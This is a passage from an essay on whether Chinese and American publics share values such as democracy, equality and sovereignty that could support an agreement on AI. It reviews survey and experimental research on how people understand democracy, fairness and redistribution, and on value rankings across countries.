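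Welzel and Kirsch argue that these answers are sincere. They reason that if people answered out of fear, state repression would predict authoritarian answers even after accounting for education, access to information and support for personal freedom, and it doesn't. But repression can limit education and information, so this test could miss much of its effect. Their explanation that education and freedom-minded values weaken authoritarian ideas is also partly circular, since their measure of those values includes support for giving people a democratic voice. The published article, *Democracy Misunderstood* (2018), is worded more carefully, and its abstract says that people understand democracy in "ambiguous" ways rather than that they "misunderstand" it.

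The results are more encouraging when people are forced to choose. *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, by Chu, Williamson and Yeung, reports a conjoint experiment in which 6,150 people in the United States, Italy, Egypt, India, Thailand and Japan picked the more democratic of two imaginary countries. Free and fair elections raised a country's chance of being picked by 17 percentage points over having no elections, and strong civil liberties raised it by 16 points over having none. Equal rights for women added 14 points, low economic inequality 10, and a leader who often follows the majority's preferences about 10. Citizens' obedience to the government made little difference.

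The two studies are compatible. Most people know that elections and liberties matter most, but many add obedience when they don't have to give up anything else for it. Chu and colleagues recruited online, so they probably also reached fewer poorly educated people, and they didn't survey China. In their results, limits on rulers mattered less than elections. A country gained only 7 to 14 points, depending on where the respondents lived, when its leader had to respect the courts and legislature instead of nearly always being able to bypass them. Chu and colleagues infer that a government could weaken its courts with less public backlash than if it cancelled an election.

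*The battle of ideas and discourses before democratic transition* (2015), by Jie Lu and Tianjian Shi, distinguishes two ideas of democracy in China. In the *liberal* idea, citizens authorise their rulers through competitive elections and can remove them. In the *guardianship* idea, able and virtuous leaders look after the people, listen to them, and decide on their behalf. Lu and Shi argue that the Communist Party has promoted guardianship under the name of democracy, building on older Confucian ideas, and that many citizens have accepted it. Someone with this view can sincerely want democracy and be satisfied with China's political system.

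Researchers can separate the two ideas by making people choose between them. The Asian Barometer, a regional survey project, has asked people which of these is most essential to democracy: narrowing the gap between rich and poor, choosing leaders in free and fair elections, not wasting public money, or being free to express political views. The first and third options are about outcomes, and the other two are about rights or procedures.

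Open questions don't suggest an answer to respondents. *Voices from within* (Yang, Zhou and Chu, 2024) analysed how Chinese people described democracy in their own words in national surveys in 2015 and 2019. Respondents mostly mentioned freedom of speech, consultation and *minben*, the traditional idea that the people are the foundation of the state and that rulers must care for them. They mentioned competitive elections less often. This partly supports Lu and Shi, but free speech is a liberal idea. Dalton also found in *Understanding Democracy* that people in other countries tend to define democracy by freedoms instead of institutions. The few mentions of elections in the open answers may be compatible with the 64% in the ratings, because people may approve of elections when somebody mentions them, and some may have been thinking of the local elections China already holds.

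### Whole-process people's democracy

Xi Jinping began using the phrase "whole-process people's democracy" in 2019, and the Chinese government set out the idea in a white paper, *China: Democracy That Works* (2021). The government calls democracy a common value of humanity and presents its own system as a form of it. It argues that the people of each country should judge whether their country is democratic, and that the test is whether they really run it. It also argues that a system isn't truly democratic if politicians court citizens before a vote and ignore them afterwards.

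The "whole process" has five parts: elections, consultation, decision-making, management and oversight. Voters directly elect deputies to people's congresses in townships and counties. Those deputies elect the congress above them, and so on up to the National People's Congress. Eight small parties advise the Communist Party but don't compete with it for power. Officials collect opinions on draft laws, and citizens can complain about how officials carry them out. The government says this system combines procedure with results, and cites falling poverty as evidence that it works. It also holds that Party leadership guarantees the system, because the Party has no interests apart from the people's. *Comparison of the Democratic Concepts of the People in Mainland China* describes the emphasis on results as "substantial democracy", in which good government matters more than procedure.

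Much of this is compatible with liberal democracy. Britain and the United States also consult the public on new rules, and many of their citizens would like politicians to listen between elections. The conflict is over what happens when the people and the Party disagree. Chinese citizens can influence what their rulers do, but they have no procedure for dismissing them. No competing party can replace the Communist Party, the Party controls who reaches high office, and the courts answer to it. In 2017, China's chief justice told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

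### Sen's case for a universal value

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that the case for democracy doesn't depend on being Western. By democracy he meant elections together with civil liberties, legal rights and uncensored news. His argument has four steps:

1. A value is universal if people everywhere have reason to hold it, whether or not they hold it now.
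2. Political freedom has *intrinsic* worth, because taking part in the life of one's community is part of living well.
3. It has *instrumental* worth, because people who can vote and protest make rulers attend to their needs.
4. It has *constructive* worth, because people work out what they need, and what is possible, partly by discussing it with one another.

None of these benefits is specific to one culture, so Sen concludes that people everywhere have reason to value democracy. Surveys can't refute this claim, because it concerns the reasons people have, not their opinions. Sen points out that when Gandhi called non-violence a universal value, he wasn't claiming that everyone was already non-violent. But negotiators need a value that the other side endorses now, and Sen's argument provides one only if it persuades the other side.

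Sen's best-known evidence concerns the instrumental step. He observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. During China's famine of 1958–61, disastrous policies continued for three years while, by his estimate, close to 30 million people died, and no newspaper or opposition party could force a change. India had famines under British rule but none on that scale after independence. However, Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that ordinary deprivation in India caused so many more deaths than it would have at China's death rate that every eight years or so the excess matched the toll of the whole Chinese famine. Democracy seems much better at preventing sudden, visible disasters than at ending chronic poverty.

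Sen also answered the claim that Asians prefer order to freedom. He noted that Asian traditions are too varied to support one political conclusion, and that Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offends him. His stronger example is from modern India, where Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975 and a mostly poor electorate voted her out in 1977. One election can't establish what poor people everywhere want, but it counts against the claim that they care only about their incomes.

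### Choosing leaders by merit

Daniel Bell, a Canadian political philosopher who has long taught in China, challenges the instrumental step in *The China Model* (2015). He argues that modern governments make difficult decisions, so leaders should have unusual intelligence, social skill and virtue. Most voters have little time or incentive to learn which candidates have these qualities. Voters also choose leaders who serve voters, although governments' decisions also affect foreigners and future generations, who can't vote. Bell prefers a system with local elections, experiments at the middle levels of government, and top leaders selected by examinations and past performance. He doesn't want established democracies to abandon elections, and he admits that China's practice falls well short of his ideal.

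In *Against Political Equality* (2019), the Chinese philosopher Tongdong Bai starts from Mencius's view that government exists to serve the people, and that the people are the right judges of whether they are satisfied. Bai argues that this doesn't make them equally good at deciding what would satisfy them. He proposes a legislature with two houses, one elected by the people and one whose members qualify through tests or experience. He would keep the rule of law and basic liberties, so his system is closer to liberal democracy than to China's present government, and his dispute with Sen is mainly about equal votes.

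Bell and Bai are right that elections often fail to produce able leaders. But the philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that, since no method reliably selects good rulers, the important problem is how to limit the damage that bad ones do. Elections let citizens remove a leader after seeing how she uses power, whereas an examination tests her once, before she has any. Bell's system needs another way to remove leaders, and the obvious candidates are rules within the ruling group, which that group can change. China's presidency, for example, had a limit of two terms until the National People's Congress abolished it in 2018.

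Someone also has to define merit. Leaders who set the tests and grade the performance can easily come to count loyalty as merit, and outsiders cannot correct them. An upper house like Bai's is less vulnerable to this because an elected house can obstruct it. Democracies can also use expertise without giving up elections, as they do with judges and central bankers, whose powers elected legislators can change.

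The appeal to future generations doesn't settle the matter. Elected politicians may well neglect them. An unelected ruler has more freedom to plan for the long term, but he can also choose not to, since he doesn't have to answer to people who don't yet exist either. Much of this disagreement is factual. If selection by merit reliably produced better government over many decades, Sen's instrumental argument would weaken, though the intrinsic argument would remain.

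### A government that grants wishes

A hard case can show where these views differ. Imagine a government whose AI asks all citizens every week what they want, predicts the effects of each policy, and delivers what most people asked for. Incomes rise, corruption disappears, and the courts settle private disputes fairly, but the citizens can't remove the government.

This could be an excellent system on a pure guardianship view. Sen could grant that it meets people's needs and still object that they have no real part in governing. He would also question where their wishes come from. If the government controls the AI that informs citizens, asks the questions and summarises the answers, it can gradually teach them to want what it already intends to do. Stated wishes are a good guide only if people can argue, organise and hear criticism that the government dislikes.

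The example is also consistent only as long as most citizens don't want the power to remove the government. If most of them asked for that power, the government would either grant it and become removable, or refuse and fail to meet their stated wishes. The government therefore has a strong reason to keep them from wanting it.

The problem gets worse over time. Suppose such a government has a 2% chance of turning bad each year, through a new leader or a change in its AI. The chance that it does so within 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Voters who could dismiss it might limit the harm to a few years, but citizens without that power have no way to end the harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit would object even if the government never changed. He holds that people are unfree whenever somebody can interfere with them at will, so a slave is unfree even if the master is kind.

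The experiment by Chu and colleagues suggests that the public might be less sure than the philosophers. If the features' effects simply add up, an unelected government that follows the majority and keeps inequality low gains 10 percentage points for each over an elected government that does neither, and loses 17 for being unelected. About 53% of respondents would then call the unelected government the more democratic of the two. If its leader can also bypass the courts and legislature, it loses another 7 to 14 points, and a majority would choose the elected government. This calculation is rough, and calling a country democratic is not the same as wanting to live there, but it suggests that good results could make many people overlook a missing election.

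The Chinese government would also reject the imaginary system, but because a machine that served the people without the Party would make the Party unnecessary.

### Preventing unaccountable power

The Chinese and US governments may both accept a narrower value, that no person, firm or state should gain unaccountable power through AI. Power is accountable when someone independent of whoever holds it can demand an explanation and impose a penalty, such as removal from office. AI threatens accountability because rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A general or company head who could replace them with AI systems would have much less to fear from refusal. Even a government that doesn't hold elections can want protection against that.

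Few polls have asked about this value directly, so the evidence comes from related questions. The most encouraging evidence concerns control over firms. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the Chinese and American publics both preferred to have governments rather than technology firms write AI rules, although not every public surveyed did. This preference shows that people want firms under control, but not that they want the government under control too.

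The best evidence on power between states concerns international law. In the 2026 edition of Nira Data's survey, 50% of respondents agreed that countries should follow international law even when it limits their freedom of action, and 31% disagreed, according to Democracy Without Borders. In the 2025 edition, more people agreed than disagreed in 85 of 100 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. But respondents may have been thinking mainly of other countries' misconduct. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that neither the Chinese nor the American public preferred international rules for AI.

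Support is least certain when it comes to people's own rulers. It is encouraging that 59% of Chinese respondents rejected a leader free of parliament and elections, but 39% approved, as did a similar or larger share worldwide. This substantial minority might welcome an AI system that gave more power to a leader they admired. The survey question also predates current AI, and it combines parliament and elections, so respondents who care about only one of them cannot say so.

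The governments would also interpret "accountable" differently. American officials would probably mean accountable to voters, legislators and courts. Chinese officials would mean accountable to the Party, whose discipline inspectors do punish powerful people but answer to its leadership. Under the Chinese interpretation, the Party could use AI to watch and control citizens without breaking the rule. The United States might likewise exempt its own military lead. Each government could sincerely oppose unaccountable power held by companies, rebels and rivals while making an exception for itself.

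China and the United States could still agree on some useful rules for AI without China accepting competitive elections or the United States approving of the Chinese Communist Party. Both governments could forbid private armies of AI agents, require more than one person to authorise the most dangerous systems, and tell each other when somebody has unlawfully taken control of one. They would find it much harder to agree on rules for how governments may use AI against their own citizens.

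Researchers could use a conjoint experiment to measure how far public support extends, varying who controls a powerful AI system (a firm, the respondent's own government, a foreign government or a joint body) and whether an independent court can shut it down. If Chinese and American respondents wanted the court to have this power even when their own government controlled the system, that would be good evidence that they oppose unaccountable power in general, not only when others hold it.

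## Egalitarianism

Liberal democracy requires that every citizen's vote count the same, but it doesn't settle how equal people should be in anything else. Amartya Sen has pointed out that nearly every political theory holds that people should be equal in something. A socialist may want equal incomes, while a libertarian wants everyone to have the same right to keep what they own. To find out whether Americans and Chinese people share egalitarian values, we have to ask what they want to equalise and among whom. Someone can want equal incomes among her compatriots and feel no duty to share anything with foreigners.

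### Equality of what, and among whom?

- *Equality of outcome*: people end up with similar incomes, wealth or well-being.
- *Equality of opportunity*: people with the same talent and willingness to work have the same chances, whatever their parents' position, though they may end up far apart.
- *Equality of status*: nobody has to treat anybody else as a superior. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that egalitarians should care more about this than about how much each person owns.
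- *Sufficiency*: everyone has enough. Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, argued in 1987 that once everybody has enough, it doesn't matter morally whether some have more. In his hands, sufficiency is a rival to equality.
- *Equality between states*: countries have the same legal standing, or similar average incomes.

In an invented example, two countries, North and South, have two residents each, and a person needs an income of 20 to live decently.

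| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes in North | 18 and 18 | 200 and 40 | 70 and 10 |
| Incomes in South | 14 and 14 | 25 and 25 | 70 and 10 |
| Outcome: gap between richest and poorest | 4 | 175 | 60 |
| Sufficiency: people with less than 20 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| States: gap between the two average incomes | 4 | 95 | 0 |
| Opportunity: chance that a child from the poorer half reaches the richer half (50% is equal) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
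| Status: people whom law or custom treats as inferior | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who cares about outcomes ranks the worlds A, C, B, from best to worst. Sufficiency gives B, C, A, and equality between states gives C, A, B. Opportunity and status can't be inferred from incomes alone, so the last two rows add that information. Ranking by opportunity gives C, B, A, and ranking by status gives B, A, C. World B is roughly what an optimist might expect from AI, with a few very rich owners in one country and enough for everybody else. Two governments could both promise that AI will serve equality and still disagree about whether World B is a success.

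### Dividing other people's money

The broadest evidence on what people consider fair comes from an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness Across the World*. The polling company Gallup put the questions to them in 2018. Each participant decided about a real pair of workers on an online labour market. One had earned $6 and the other nothing (the researchers adjusted the sum to local prices). The participant could leave the money alone, change the split to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. She heard one of three stories, which the researchers assigned at random:

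- *Luck*: a lottery had decided who got the $6.
- *Merit*: the more productive worker had got the $6.
- *Cost*: a lottery had decided, and half of any money she moved would disappear.

Her choice determined what two real people received, but she neither paid nor gained anything herself.

The researchers scored the result with the Gini index, which here equals 1 when one worker keeps everything, 0.5 after the partial split and 0 when both get the same. The average was 0.366 in the luck version and 0.678 in the merit version, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. In the cost version, it was 0.417. The reason for the inequality therefore mattered about six times as much as the waste from correcting it. This is evidence against the view of economists who expect people to accept inequality mainly because redistribution is inefficient.

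*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) estimates the share of people who hold each of three views. *Egalitarians* consider any difference unfair, *meritocrats* accept differences that come from performance, and *libertarians* accept differences whatever the cause. Suppose that 30% of a country's participants divide the money equally in the merit version, and that 25% allow a difference in the luck version. Then 30% are egalitarians, 25% are libertarians, and the remaining 45% are meritocrats, who would allow a difference for merit but not for luck. The method can't classify any individual, because each person heard only one version. It also assumes that nobody would allow a difference for luck but not for merit.

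In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the United States had many more libertarians than Norway, and Norway had many more egalitarians, but the two countries had similar shares of meritocrats. This suggests that Americans stand out more for accepting inequality caused by luck than for rewarding merit. Richer countries generally had more meritocrats (a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of income per head), while China and India had few.

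Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) ranked the 60 countries in draft slides, also called *Fairness Across the World*. In the first two columns below, 1 marks the most equal result. In the last column, 1 marks the country where merit raised inequality the most.

| Country | Luck | Merit | Effect of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| France | 9 | 17 | 13 |
| Britain | 14 | 35 | 14 |
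| United States | 28 | 57 | 11 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 33 |
| Spain | 46 | 43 | 39 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 |

The rankings may have shifted a little before the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026, and countries near the middle are close together. Still, the table shows that the American and Chinese publics rank next to each other when the better worker has earned the money, and both mostly let her keep it, but they rank far apart when a lottery decided who got it. European countries don't all rank together either. Germans and Spaniards left more inequality after luck than Americans did.

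AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, reports that a majority in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. They may have had reasons other than thinking luck is fair. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, points out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that some cultures have no concept of luck and find meaning in everything that happens. A participant who thinks the winner was meant to have the money isn't rewarding luck as an American would understand it. Others may dislike meddling in strangers' pay, or may have left the money alone because that was the first option listed.

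The same pattern appears when the recipients are children. *Fair or Unfair?*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway divided real money between children. The adults in Shanghai tolerated more inequality and cared less whether merit or chance had caused it. They also agreed more strongly that children should learn that life isn't always fair, and in both places, people who thought so allowed more inequality. That belief may explain part of the difference, though people could also have adopted it to justify choices they would have made anyway.

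China looks quite different when people are asked directly. NHH's *Inequality acceptance in China* summarises a survey in which Chinese respondents, much like Americans, called hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. They supported government redistribution far more than Americans did, and about as much as Germans. Yet 20% of Chinese adults said the government should not redistribute income at all, a higher share than in the United States, according to another article in Science Norway.

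These findings are compatible if many Chinese people think narrowing gaps is a job for the state, not for a bystander with $6 to divide. Support for redistribution is also a politically safe answer in China, where "common prosperity" is an official slogan. If Chinese people do leave redistribution to the state, they could welcome a public fund that shares AI profits even though they wouldn't take a lottery prize away from a stranger. If they were giving the safe answer, the experiment better reflects their views, and public pressure for such a fund would be weak.

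### Unfair, or only unequal?

In *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017), the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom review existing research and argue that people object to unfairness rather than to inequality itself. In many laboratory studies, participants share money that nobody has earned, so the equal split is also the fair one and the results can't show whether people want equality or fairness. When researchers separate the two, people usually choose fairness. In one study, young children had to divide five erasers between two boys as a reward for cleaning a room. Most chose to throw the fifth eraser away rather than give one boy more, but when they heard that one boy had done more of the work, they gave it to him. Adults who describe their ideal society also choose an unequal one, in which the richest fifth own about three times as much as the poorest fifth.

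The 60-country experiment supports this view on average, since people accepted nearly twice as much inequality when the winner had worked better. But it also shows that people in Oslo and Shanghai may agree that unfair inequality is wrong and still disagree about whether a lottery prize is unfair. Egalitarians are also too numerous to ignore. In *What do people value in equality?*, a review of mostly American and Western research, Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) report that 38.7% of respondents would equalise starting opportunities, 25.6% would equalise final outcomes and 35.2% would do neither.

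People can accept unequal pay and still think incomes in their country are too unequal. *Great Plains, Few Peaks* (Bechert and Osberg, 2026) uses a 2019 survey of 51,582 people in 34 countries, including the United States and India. Respondents said what the chairman of a large national company and an unskilled factory worker should earn. In the average country, the median respondent thought the chairman should earn about five times as much. In American listed companies in 2024, the typical chief executive earned about 372 times as much as the typical factory worker. In the average country, 81.5% of respondents agreed that income differences in their country were too large.

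Bechert and Osberg also calculate that differences between countries' averages account for only 4.9% of the variation in these fair pay ratios, and that most of the rest comes from the least egalitarian fifth in each country. They conclude that egalitarian majorities think much alike almost everywhere. The medians support this conclusion, but the percentages depend a good deal on how variation is measured. A fair ratio can't go far below 1 and has no upper limit, so a few enormous answers dominate any measure that squares distances from the average. If nine people say 5 and one says 100, that one person accounts for 90% of the variation.

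Grimalda and colleagues find that concern about inequality has risen in Western countries while demand for redistribution has not. Telling people how unequal their country is changes their estimates but barely changes the policies they want. Some people distrust the government that would spend the tax money, although experiments that raised trust didn't raise support for redistribution. Others think the poor haven't worked hard enough to deserve help.

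Hypothetical questions are probably a decent way to learn what people consider fair, even though respondents have nothing at stake when they say that a chairman earns too much. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that high stakes didn't significantly change people's measured fairness views, and that most people took positions between strict equality and a strict hands-off approach. Answers to hypothetical questions don't show how much people would pay to bring about what they consider fair.

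The people who would have to pay the most may also be more accepting of inequality. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) found that MBA students at an Ivy League university accepted more inequality than the average American. If the people who run AI companies share these students' views, they will consider a more unequal division fair than the public would.

### Compatriots and foreigners

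The research above concerns inequality within one country, or between individuals whose nationality didn't matter. In *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection*, Bai, Gauri and Fiske (2021) asked about the world as a whole. They surveyed 5,772 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, China, Japan, Britain, Germany, Spain, Colombia and Guatemala. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

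Five of the statements concern sharing, such as that citizens should accept a lower standard of living if this increases global equality. Participants averaged 3.39 on these, and 46% were on the cosmopolitan side of the midpoint. The other four concern harm, such as that it is as bad when one's own army accidentally kills foreign civilians as when a foreign army kills one's compatriots. Participants averaged 5.27 on these, and 95% were on the cosmopolitan side. A habit of agreeing can't explain the gap, because agreement was the cosmopolitan answer to all nine statements.

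Bai and colleagues conclude that people separate protecting foreigners from benefiting them. But agreeing with the statements about sharing mostly means accepting being poorer, while agreeing with those about harm only means judging that two things are equally bad. If the harm statements had said that citizens must accept higher taxes to protect foreigners from attack, far fewer than 95% might have agreed. The results show that hardly anybody claims foreign deaths matter less, which is useful for a treaty on dangerous AI, but they don't show how much people would spend to prevent those deaths.

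Americans were the least willing to share (an average of 2.93) and Spaniards the most (4.01), with Chinese respondents in between. But Spaniards had left more inequality in place than Americans when dividing a stranger's lottery winnings, so a public's views on one type of equality don't reliably predict its views on another. Japan scored lowest on harm, at 4.55, still well above the midpoint.

Participants could agree with these nine statements without giving anything up, but the researchers also gave each of them an extra dollar to divide between an education charity in their own country and its worldwide counterpart, Teach for All. Half the participants had to donate the whole dollar, so generosity to foreigners cost them nothing. The other half could keep the money, and they gave Teach for All 19 cents less on average. People who scored one point higher on sharing gave it about 4 cents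 more. The scores do predict behaviour, but the option to keep the money changed donations as much as moving almost the full length of the scale.

Economists have measured the same preference for one's own group more finely in 60 countries by asking people to divide a hypothetical sum between a member of their own group and a stranger. People who favour their own group less also tend to hold more left-wing views, though this varies between cultures. Where people treat strangers more like their own group, they also trust a wider range of people. Democracy seems to make people care more about those outside their own group. If so, the Chinese public may be slower to accept duties to foreigners than its income alone would suggest. However, the way people divide hypothetical money is weak evidence of what they would actually give.

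Support for global redistribution is surprisingly high when researchers describe a specific policy. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch, 2025) draws on surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries and more detailed follow-up surveys of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain. One policy would charge for carbon emissions worldwide and use the proceeds to pay every adult the same basic income. About three-quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it, even though the typical American would lose money.

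Respondents could support the policy in a survey without giving anything up, so the researchers tested whether that support was sincere. In a list experiment, they found no sign that people had overstated it. Majorities were also willing to sign a petition, and hypothetical political platforms did better when they included such policies. These checks make it unlikely that respondents were just trying to look generous, but they don't show whether Americans would still support the policy after an opponent had spent a year telling them how much they would lose.

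Even so, American support for this policy is hard to reconcile with the American score of 2.93 in the eight-country study. The wording probably matters a good deal, since a carbon charge with a dividend sounds like a fair rule for everybody, while "accept a reduction in their standard of living" sounds like a loss. *Public International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) found that support for global redistribution fell only slightly when fewer countries took part. A small coalition could therefore begin redistribution more easily than it could begin a halt to AI development.

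### Sharing the gains from AI

People who want to reward merit but not luck have to decide which one produced an AI fortune. Its owners can say that they took large risks and that their engineers worked very hard. Critics can answer that the models learned from text and pictures made by millions of people who received nothing, and that much depended on the luck of holding the right shares or chips at the right time. In the United States, this argument could change many people's minds about who should have the money. The Chinese participants in the 60-country experiment treated luck and merit much more alike, so a campaign that called AI profits a windfall would probably have less effect in China. An appeal to the state's duty to reduce inequality might work better.

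Owners often defend large fortunes by pointing to the innovations and jobs behind them. Grimalda and colleagues tested this defense in an experiment. Americans from the richest and poorest fifths of the population decided how much money to transfer from a real entrepreneur, who earned more than $100,000, to a real person who earned less than $10,000. Participants did not transfer detectably different amounts when the entrepreneur's firm held many patents or employed more than 1,000 people. They transferred about 2 percentage points less from entrepreneurs who worked more than ten hours a day, and nearly 4 points less to recipients who worked less than six. AI companies may therefore gain little public tolerance for their profits by innovating. People who stop working because of AI could also lose sympathy if others blame them for it, although someone whose job has disappeared has a better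 excuse than the recipients in this experiment.

Most proposals so far concern one country's citizens. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* listed options ranging from grants for retraining workers to taxes on AI use and public funds that own a stake in the industry. That month, Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" and a 32-hour working week. These ideas serve different kinds of equality. Retraining promotes equal opportunity, a fund that pays everyone the same dividend narrows differences in outcomes, and a shorter working week with no loss of pay shifts income from owners to workers. A politician who supports one of them as a way of "sharing the benefits" may well oppose the others.

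The best-known proposal for the world as a whole is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1% of everything the world produces. Most companies will never earn that much, so making the promise costs almost nothing. That makes it easier to sign, but it also makes signing weak evidence of a company's priorities.

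The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI share this worry. Governments mostly promise poorer countries training and access to AI, and rarely money. In the terms used above, they offer opportunity between states. A country with free access to a foreign model can raise its productivity, but the model's owners keep the profits and can cut off access.

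Pollsters have asked many people whether AI will destroy jobs, but far fewer who should receive the profits. Hardly any surveys make people choose between compatriots and foreigners. The eight-country study suggests that nearly everyone would endorse a rule against harming foreigners with AI, and that about half would share AI's benefits even if their own living standards fell. It could underestimate support for sharing, since its statements describe a country growing poorer. If AI made the United States 20% richer and the government gave away a tenth of the gain, Americans would still be 18% richer than before. People may find it easier to share an increase than to accept a cut. But they quickly come to regard new income as theirs, and voters who see China as a rival may object to any gift that strengthens it.

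### Enough for everyone

Sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough, might attract people who reject equality. A meritocrat can accept a minimum income and still reward the best workers above it. An egalitarian can accept it as a first step. Only a strict libertarian has to object, because other people would have to pay for it.

Ending extreme poverty would also cost far less than closing the gap between rich and poor. Suppose AI produced $1 trillion a year to share, a little under 1% of world output. Divided equally among 8 billion people, it would give each about $125. Divided among the roughly 800 million people who, by the World Bank's count, live on less than $3 a day, it would give each $1,250, more than a year's income at that poverty line. A sum that would hardly narrow the gap between rich and poor could, on paper, end extreme poverty if it reached the right people.

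The best evidence that people prefer a minimum income comes from experiments in which their own pay depended on the choice. *Choosing Justice* (1992), by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, describes these experiments. Small groups of students, mainly in North America but also in Poland, had to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew whether they would be rich or poor. The researchers then randomly assigned each student an income from a distribution that fitted the principle, and paid them accordingly. The great majority of groups chose to maximize average income provided that nobody fell below a minimum, and hardly any chose to limit the gap between rich and poor.

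Those participants were students, and none of the groups was Chinese or Indian. The 60-country experiment covers both countries but can't settle the matter, because a $6 bonus doesn't determine whether anyone has enough to live on. Equality between generations ranked low in the seven-country survey, but that is only indirect evidence that people prefer a minimum.

At home, the Chinese and American governments both endorse a minimum standard of living, but they attach conditions to it and do not aim for equal incomes. China announced in 2021 that it had ended extreme poverty by its own standard. Later that year, Xi Jinping wrote that common prosperity did not mean making everyone equal, and he warned against welfare that supports the lazy. The United States provides food aid to poor people but requires many adults to work or train in return.

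Governments give a minimum for people abroad much lower priority than one for their own citizens. The United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, in 2025, although almost any American official would say that people abroad should have enough to eat. Agreement on a minimum could also weaken once somebody proposes an amount. Few people would call $3 a day too generous, but if AI made rich countries several times richer, their citizens might come to think that "enough" includes good medical care, education and access to AI systems. That minimum would cost far more, and paying for it would become more like paying for equality.

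## Basic moral rules, security, prosperity and sovereignty

Negotiators could base an agreement on AI on more ordinary values than survival, democracy or equality. People nearly everywhere say they care about keeping their word, staying safe, earning a good living and running their own country. How much these values help depends on how people rank them, and on whether one country can have what it wants without another losing it.

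### Ten values in 63 countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise. He reasoned that every human group has to meet its members' bodily needs, coordinate their behaviour and keep itself going, and he derived the values from these requirements. The values form a circle, in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. A daughter who decides for herself to leave her parents' religion, for example, acts on self-direction and against tradition. Concern for others (benevolence and universalism) lies opposite personal success and dominance (achievement and power).

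Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people in 63 countries rank the ten values. Respondents rated items such as "honest" or "social order" as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). They used the 45 items whose meaning was nearly the same across countries, and centred the averages. Their data, mostly collected between 1988 and 1998, came from broad samples of adults in 13 countries, teachers in 56 and students in 54. The table shows the average ranking in the 13 countries and the rankings for two other groups.

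| Value | Goal | 13 countries | Singapore teachers | US students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one sees often | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= | 5 | 4 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people, and nature | 2= | 4 | 7 |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 5 | 3 | 5 |
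| Achievement | Success by social standards | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Most countries came close to the average. When Schwartz and Bardi correlated each country's ten ratings with those of the other countries, the typical correlation was 0.92 for adults, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Chinese respondents were somewhat further from the average, with 0.83 for 208 factory workers in Shanghai, 0.81 for students and 0.75 for teachers. American teachers scored 0.95 and American students 0.89. Students in six African countries differed most, with an average of 0.73. The black African samples put conformity first, which Schwartz and Bardi tentatively attribute to growing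 up in large, crowded households where people have to obey rules to get along.

Schwartz and Bardi also suggest why the usual order of values is so common. Families and small groups fall apart unless their members help one another, so parents everywhere teach benevolence. Self-direction makes people work hard and solve problems without causing conflict, whereas people who pursue power often harm others. This explanation is plausible, but Schwartz and Bardi came up with it after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that no evidence settles the question.

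The ranking is less useful for diplomacy than it looks. Benevolence means concern for people one sees often, so concern for foreigners comes under universalism, which fell to seventh place among American students. Respondents also described only their own lives, and someone who doesn't want to dominate her colleagues may still want her country to dominate its rivals.

### How similar averages hide disagreement

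The published ratings of the Singaporean teachers and the American students have a correlation of only 0.47 with each other, although each group has a correlation of 0.89 with the average for its occupation. Without power, which both groups put last, the correlation between them falls to about 0.2. Some of this gap is between teachers and students, but most of it is probably between Singapore and the United States, since teachers and students worldwide have very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.93). High correlations with an average come partly from agreement about which values matter least, while political disputes are usually about the values that matter most.

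A country's average can also differ from the view of every person who lives there. Suppose half of the people rate freedom 6, benevolence 5 and security 2, and the other half rate them 2, 5 and 6. The averages are 4, 5 and 4, so benevolence ranks first although nobody ranked it first.

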